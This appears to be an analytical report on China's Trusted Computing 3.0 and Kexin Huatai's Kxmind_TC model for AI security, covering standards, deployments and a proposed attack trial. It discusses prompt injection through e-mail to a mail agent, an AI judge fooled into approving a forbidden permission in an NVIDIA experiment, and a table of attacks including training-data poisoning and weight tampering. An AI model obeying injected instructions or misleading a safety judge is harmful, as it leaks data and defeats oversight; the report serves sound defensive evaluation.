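In July 2026, the Chinese trusted computing company Kexin Huatai launched Kxmind_TC, a language model for system security. *Kxmind_TC可信计算技术大模型的发布带来AI系统安全新基因* (2026), a promotional article about the launch, concedes that current trusted computing products are still limited to static protection for individual hosts and struggle with the changing behaviour of large models and agents. This differs from the claim about prompt injection that 中华网 had published about two weeks earlier, in a June article that named one of Kexin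 Huatai's products as an example of what Trusted Computing 3.0 could do for AI.

Kexin Huatai argues that security means allowing only expected behaviour, and that rules can no longer determine what is expected of an AI system. It therefore wants a specialised language model to make this judgement, which it calls governing models with models. The diagnosis is right for the mail agent, because a list of subjects and objects cannot show whether anyone at the company asked for the contract to go out. A language model could determine that nobody had by reading the employee's request and the stranger's message.

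A language model used as the judge, however, gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time and lets people work out in advance what it will refuse. The model is only probably right, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through the text it has to read. Kexin Huatai says the protection system will keep enforcing its policy even if an attacker controls the computing side. Separate hardware can stop the attacker from altering the judge's code or weights, but not from misleading it with a persuasive e-mail.

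An NVIDIA experiment on a different system gives some idea of the error rate. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that attacking agents spent a total of nine hours trying to get permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about their proposals and wrongly approved one that would have granted this permission.

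At that rate, if the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 288 attempts and a 91% chance after 1,000. But the estimate rests on one error, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%, which would give the attacker an even chance after about 50 attempts. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a wording that works once will probably work again on other machines with the same judge.

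The wrong approval did no damage in NVIDIA's experiment because OpenShell's fixed check rejected the new policy before it took effect. That result depends on how the two are combined. Let R be the set of actions that the rules allow and J the set that the judge approves. There are two simple ways to use them together:

- If an action needs both approvals, the agent can do what is in R ∩ J. This set is never larger than R, so a mistaken judge can't give the agent anything that the rules forbid.
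- If the judge can overrule the rules, the agent can do what is in R ∪ J. Anyone who fools the judge can then get past the rules as well.

NVIDIA recommends the stricter arrangement, in which risk signals such as anomaly scores may reduce an agent's authority but must never increase it. For the mail agent, the judge would then stop many of the injected mails, and the fixed rules would still protect the company when the judge failed. If the judge could also grant permissions, a clever enough message might get the stranger the staff list, which the fixed rules would have blocked.

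A judge that can only refuse actions will still sometimes block legitimate work, as rules about behaviour do, and employees may soon want a way to overrule it. In its announcement, Kexin Huatai gives no rate for wrong refusals or wrong approvals, and doesn't say whether Kxmind_TC can approve an action that the rules forbid.

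## Where are these systems required and used, and have they been shown to work?

Testing is needed to show whether Trusted Computing 3.0 stops attacks. Its supporters often cite Chinese national standards and large deployments as evidence for it, but these show only that operators have to install it and that some have done so.

### China's classified protection scheme

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the classified protection scheme, which sorts information systems into five levels by how much harm an attack on them could do. Critical infrastructure belongs at level 3 or above. The baseline requirements are in *GB/T 22239-2019*, which the standards seller ChineseStandard.net still listed as valid in October 2025. *Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (GB/T 28448-2019), a companion standard for assessors, quotes each requirement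 and explains how to check it.

The most important clauses for a server are those on malicious code and those on "trusted verification", which means checking software from a root of trust upwards.

| Level | What operators may verify | Checks while applications run | After a failed check | What operators shall use against malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boot and system programs | None | Alarm | Anti-malware software or an equivalent |
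| 2 | Also important settings and applications | None | Alarm, and a record sent to the security management centre | The same |
| 3 | The same | At "key" execution steps | The same | Anti-malware measures or active immunity |
| 4 | The same | At "all" execution steps | Also correlation with other events | Active immunity |

Neither standard sets out requirements for level 5, which has its own special management.

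Dynamic verification applies to an application's key execution steps (关键执行环节) at level 3 and to all execution steps (所有执行环节) at level 4. GB/T 28448-2019's own definitions don't include "execution step". Taken literally, "all" could mean every instruction the processor runs, which no outside monitor could check. A practical reading might cover every program start, library load and sensitive system call.

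Trusted verification is optional at all four levels, because the clauses use 可 ("may") rather than 应 ("shall"), the word for binding requirements in Chinese standards. The clauses include an alarm but do not mention blocking. A server with an ordinary TPM and software that raises an alarm after a mismatch could plausibly satisfy the wording at levels 1 and 2.

Two binding clauses at level 4 require operators to use an "active immunity trusted verification mechanism" to recognise and block intrusions and viruses, and to verify devices that join the network. Neither clause mentions the TPCM or hardware. A level 4 operator must have active immunity, but basing its verification on a root of trust is optional. Whether the operator has to buy a TPCM therefore depends on what else an assessor will accept as active immunity.

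### What an assessor checks

GB/T 28448-2019 distinguishes examining a system (looking at its documents and settings) from testing it (making it produce a result). For trusted verification at level 3, assessors examine whether the system checks its software at start-up and at key steps, then test whether it raises an alarm and sends a record. An assessor could do this test by altering one program and waiting for the alarm, but this would not show whether the system detects an attack that reuses approved code.

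At level 3, assessors check active immunity only by examination, and an operator can pass with up-to-date antivirus software that blocks what it detects. Level 3 assessments also include vulnerability scans and penetration tests, but these look for high-risk flaws in the whole system and don't compare it with the same system without a trusted platform control module (TPCM).

If trusted verification is missing, the assessor marks the item as not met, even though the clause uses the word "may". The seriousness of that finding is judged separately. A draft guide for assessors, *High Risk Assessment Guidelines for classified protection evaluation of cyber security* (2019), lists failures that can justify a high-risk rating, but its cases for networks, boundaries and individual devices do not include missing trusted verification.

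The 2019 draft guide quotes the level 4 clause on active immunity but treats antivirus software as an acceptable way to meet it. The failure it describes under that clause is a Windows computer with no antivirus software, or with virus definitions more than a month old, and its remedy is to install antivirus software. Under the same draft, an internet-facing device with a serious, published and unpatched flaw can be high-risk at any level, whether or not attack code exists.

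Neither the general requirements nor the extra ones for cloud, mobile, connected devices and industrial control deal specifically with AI. The assessor's list of computing equipment includes servers, terminals and network devices but not accelerators, so an assessor could follow it fully without asking who checks an accelerator's firmware.

A different clause may better protect model weights. At level 3, operators must protect the integrity of important business data in storage, using checksums or cryptography, and assessors must tamper with such data to see whether the system detects the change and recovers. Model weights could reasonably count as important business data. An ordinary signed hash and a clean backup would meet this requirement without a TPCM.

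### Rules and recommendations for AI

China's main guidance on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 2.0 in September 2025. The new version kept the first version's four parts, on principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines, and added a more detailed risk classification and principles for grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as a roadmap for standards and emphasises its increased focus on the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

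These concerns don't necessarily lead to a TPCM. Someone who downloads an open model and misuses it on a private computer won't install a protection system that stops the misuse.

Chinese experts on AI infrastructure don't all recommend Trusted Computing 3.0 either. In *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei and colleagues (2026) studied the security of the country's AI computing centres. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, of which Shen Changxiang is a member, funded the study. They recommend domestic chips, compulsory quotas for domestic key components, and strict evaluation of foreign chips from design to final assembly, but don't propose a TPCM or a second protection system.

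The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance continues to write its own standards. In March 2026 it completed a draft for comment, *Reference Architecture for Trusted Depth Defense to Information Systems*, which includes a principle of covering several layers of a system. Such group standards are voluntary.

### The comparison with NIST

In its June 2026 article, 中华网 argued that Trusted Computing 3.0 closely matches a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The article says that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this note on 8 April 2026. It names four aims and pairs each with a feature of the Chinese design:

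| Aim | Matching feature, according to 中华网 | What the feature doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A hardware root of trust | Attacks through approved code or a model's inputs |
| Reliability | Repeated measurement | An unchanged model that gives wrong answers |
| Explainability | Audit logs | Why the model gave an answer |
| Privacy | Encryption with Chinese algorithms | What an approved program does with personal data after decryption |

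Logs and hashes only loosely match NIST's definitions of explainability and reliability. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying an AI system's operation. A log entry can show that an agent opened a contract at 10:05, but not why the model chose to open it. The framework defines reliability as performing as required without failure, which a hash can't establish.

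The article does not quote NIST calling for a hardware root of trust, a TPCM or a second system beside the computer. It shows at most that the architecture and the NIST note share some aims. NVIDIA could use the same method to claim that confidential computing matches the note, by pairing attestation with security and encrypted memory with privacy.

Wang Zhihong and colleagues cite an August 2025 NIST concept paper on adapting SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI. They conclude from it that an AI system's security is closely tied to its underlying infrastructure. The catalogue already includes an optional control for verifying the boot process. A TPCM could help to meet it, but so could a TPM with measured boot.

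中华网 also says that the classified protection scheme incorporates Trusted Computing 3.0, and that national standards such as GB/T 29829-2013 provide a basis for compliance. The first claim is partly true, since active immunity appears in the clauses for levels 3 and 4. But GB/T 29829-2013 covers the cryptographic support platform, the part of the design closest to a TPM, so it isn't evidence that anyone has standardised or tested the TPCM's ability to stop attacks.

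### The deployments that supporters cite

By 2016, the architecture's developers were reporting that it had been used successfully in the national power grid's dispatching system and in "CCTV" systems. "CCTV" apparently meant the state broadcaster, China Central Television, although the English version of their account expands it as closed-circuit television. They said these projects had built defences in line with level 4 of the classified protection scheme.

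The more recent examples are two AI appliances, which are servers sold with a language model installed. One is from Kexin Huatai and runs DeepSeek's models, and the other is from Xuanji Anchen.

| Deployment | What was installed | Who reports success | Comparison, attack test or incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Central Television | Trusted computing products with "active defence" | The architecture's developers | None given |
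| Power-grid dispatch | The same | The architecture's developers | None given |
| Kexin Huatai's DeepSeek appliance | An AI server with Trusted Computing 3.0 | 中华网 | None given |
| Xuanji Anchen's large-model appliance | An AI server with Trusted Computing 3.0 | 中华网 | None given |

The developers' account of the first two omits the number of machines, the policies and the share of attacks blocked. The reference to level 4 doesn't show that these systems meet the clauses on active immunity, because the scheme still used its 2008 baseline in 2016 and those clauses came in 2019.

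中华网 says that the appliances' makers have deeply integrated Trusted Computing 3.0 with mainstream AI frameworks and that customers can install the products quickly. The article names no customer, gives no test data, and ends with a disclaimer that it is for reference only and is not a basis for buying or selling. It is good evidence that vendors offer such appliances, but not that the appliances resist attack.

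Even a clean incident record from a few large users would be weak evidence that the protection works. Suppose that 5% of comparable organisations suffer a ransomware infection in a given year. If the protection did nothing, the chance that two protected organisations would both escape infection that year would still be about 90%, because 0.95² is about 0.90. For ten organisations, the chance that all escaped would be about 60%. It would fall below 5% only with 59 or more. Organisations that run a power grid or a national broadcaster also tend to isolate their networks and employ more security staff, so a good record might be due to those measures.

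In 2016, the developers themselves wanted more evidence. Zhang and colleagues claimed that their approach could make information systems immune to known and unknown threats, and called trusted computing the only realistic option for the assurance they wanted. In the same paper, they also said that a lack of standards had seriously restricted the field, and asked for pilot projects in key industries to identify problems and summarise the lessons. Published results from such pilots would be far more useful than another list of users.

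### Independent tests

There is very little independent evidence about TPCMs and TSBs. The available sources include the national standards, the alliance's specifications, Huawei and openEuler documentation, the developers' papers and patent filings, and promotional articles. None of those described here reports a penetration test in which an outside team compared a server with and without the protection. Nor do they give a vulnerability history for any TPCM or TSB product, or independent figures for slowdown, false alarms and administrators' time on a working AI server.

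Chinese ministries or the grid operator may have run such tests and kept the results secret, which would be normal for critical infrastructure, but outsiders can't give weight to results they haven't seen. The shortage of published vulnerabilities isn't reassuring either. Researchers found the flaws in TPMs by examining real chips in detail, and a product that few outsiders have examined will have few known flaws whether or not it is secure.

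Security certificates would help fill the gap only if they covered the right properties. A certificate for the cryptographic module could show that it implements the Chinese algorithms correctly, but not whether an intruder can stop the agent in the operating system from reporting. Certification can also miss flaws, as it did with the Infineon chips that generated weak keys.

Assessors have also lacked good methods and tools for testing roots of trust. In a useful basic test, the tester would try to reach the TPCM's memory from the host, change each link in the chain of trust, and alter protected code while it runs. The tester should read the TPCM's responses over a direct hardware connection, since a compromised host could falsify them. Passing would show that the functions exist, which assessors must establish before they can find out how well the functions protect an AI system.

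### A trial that would be informative

An independent team could test the protection system by attacking the same AI server with and without it. GB/T 40650-2021 makes this easier because it defines a disabled state for the TPCM, so the team could use two identical servers and switch the module off in one.

The server without an active TPCM should still have good conventional protection, including Secure Boot, measured boot with a TPM, a properly configured IOMMU, ordinary application control and current patches. Otherwise the TPCM would get credit for stopping attacks that a much cheaper list of approved programs could have stopped. The protected server should have the same protections, plus the TPCM and TSB set to block.

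The attacks need to cover every part of an AI system, and the testers should define success by the harm done:

| Target | Attack | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant poisoned examples before anyone approves the data | The finished model shows the hidden behaviour |
| Stored weights | Edit the weights file | The server answers with the edited model |
| Weights in memory | Copy them as a dishonest administrator, or change them through a DPU | The weights leave the server, or the answers change |
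| Inference code | Slip in a malicious library | The library runs |
| Firmware | Replace the firmware of the BMC or an accelerator | The server runs it after a restart |
| Model inputs | Exploit a flaw in the image decoder with new code, reused code and altered data | The attacker gains forbidden access |
| Agent's tools | Hide instructions in an e-mail | A confidential document reaches a stranger |
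| Protection system | Attack the TPCM, the agent in the kernel and the management centre | The attacker can approve a program or silence an alarm |

Wang Zhihong and colleagues describe a precedent for the library attack. In 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. A list of approved hashes would block such a package only until an administrator approved it as part of a routine update. The trial's administrators should therefore handle updates as they normally would, without knowing which one the attackers have altered.

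The attackers should have the product's documentation and equal time on both servers. Half the teams should start with the protected server and half with the other, because a team will learn things from the first server that help with the second. The vendor can help configure the product but should have no veto over publication.

The number of attacks matters too. Suppose the teams make 20 distinct attempts on each server, and ten succeed without the TPCM and five with it. The success rate falls by 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 54, so the difference could be due to chance. With 60 attempts on each server and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 8 to 42. Repeating one technique 60 times wouldn't count, because those attempts aren't independent.

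Testers should report the results for each target separately, because the overall block rate depends on the mix of attacks. If a TPCM blocked 90% of attacks that start a new program and no prompt injections, it would block 45% of an even mix of the two. If only a tenth of the attacks started new programs, it would block 9%, so a vendor could accurately report either figure by choosing the mix.

A second phase would measure the burden of the protection in ordinary use. Both servers could handle the same work for 90 days, with regular patches, new model versions and at least one firmware update. The testers would count false alarms, wrongly refused operations, hours of downtime and the time administrators spent approving hashes. They would also measure how much the protection slows model loading, the first token of an answer and text generation. These measurements should cover light and heavy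 traffic, because the overhead of confidential computing varies widely with the workload.

Downtime could decide whether the product is worth buying. The draft *High Risk Assessment Guidelines* class a system as needing high availability if it must work at least 99.9% of the time. That allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year, or just over two hours in a 90-day trial. If one forgotten hash kept the server off for an afternoon, the downtime would exceed the trial's limit, even if the TPCM had blocked every attack in the first phase.
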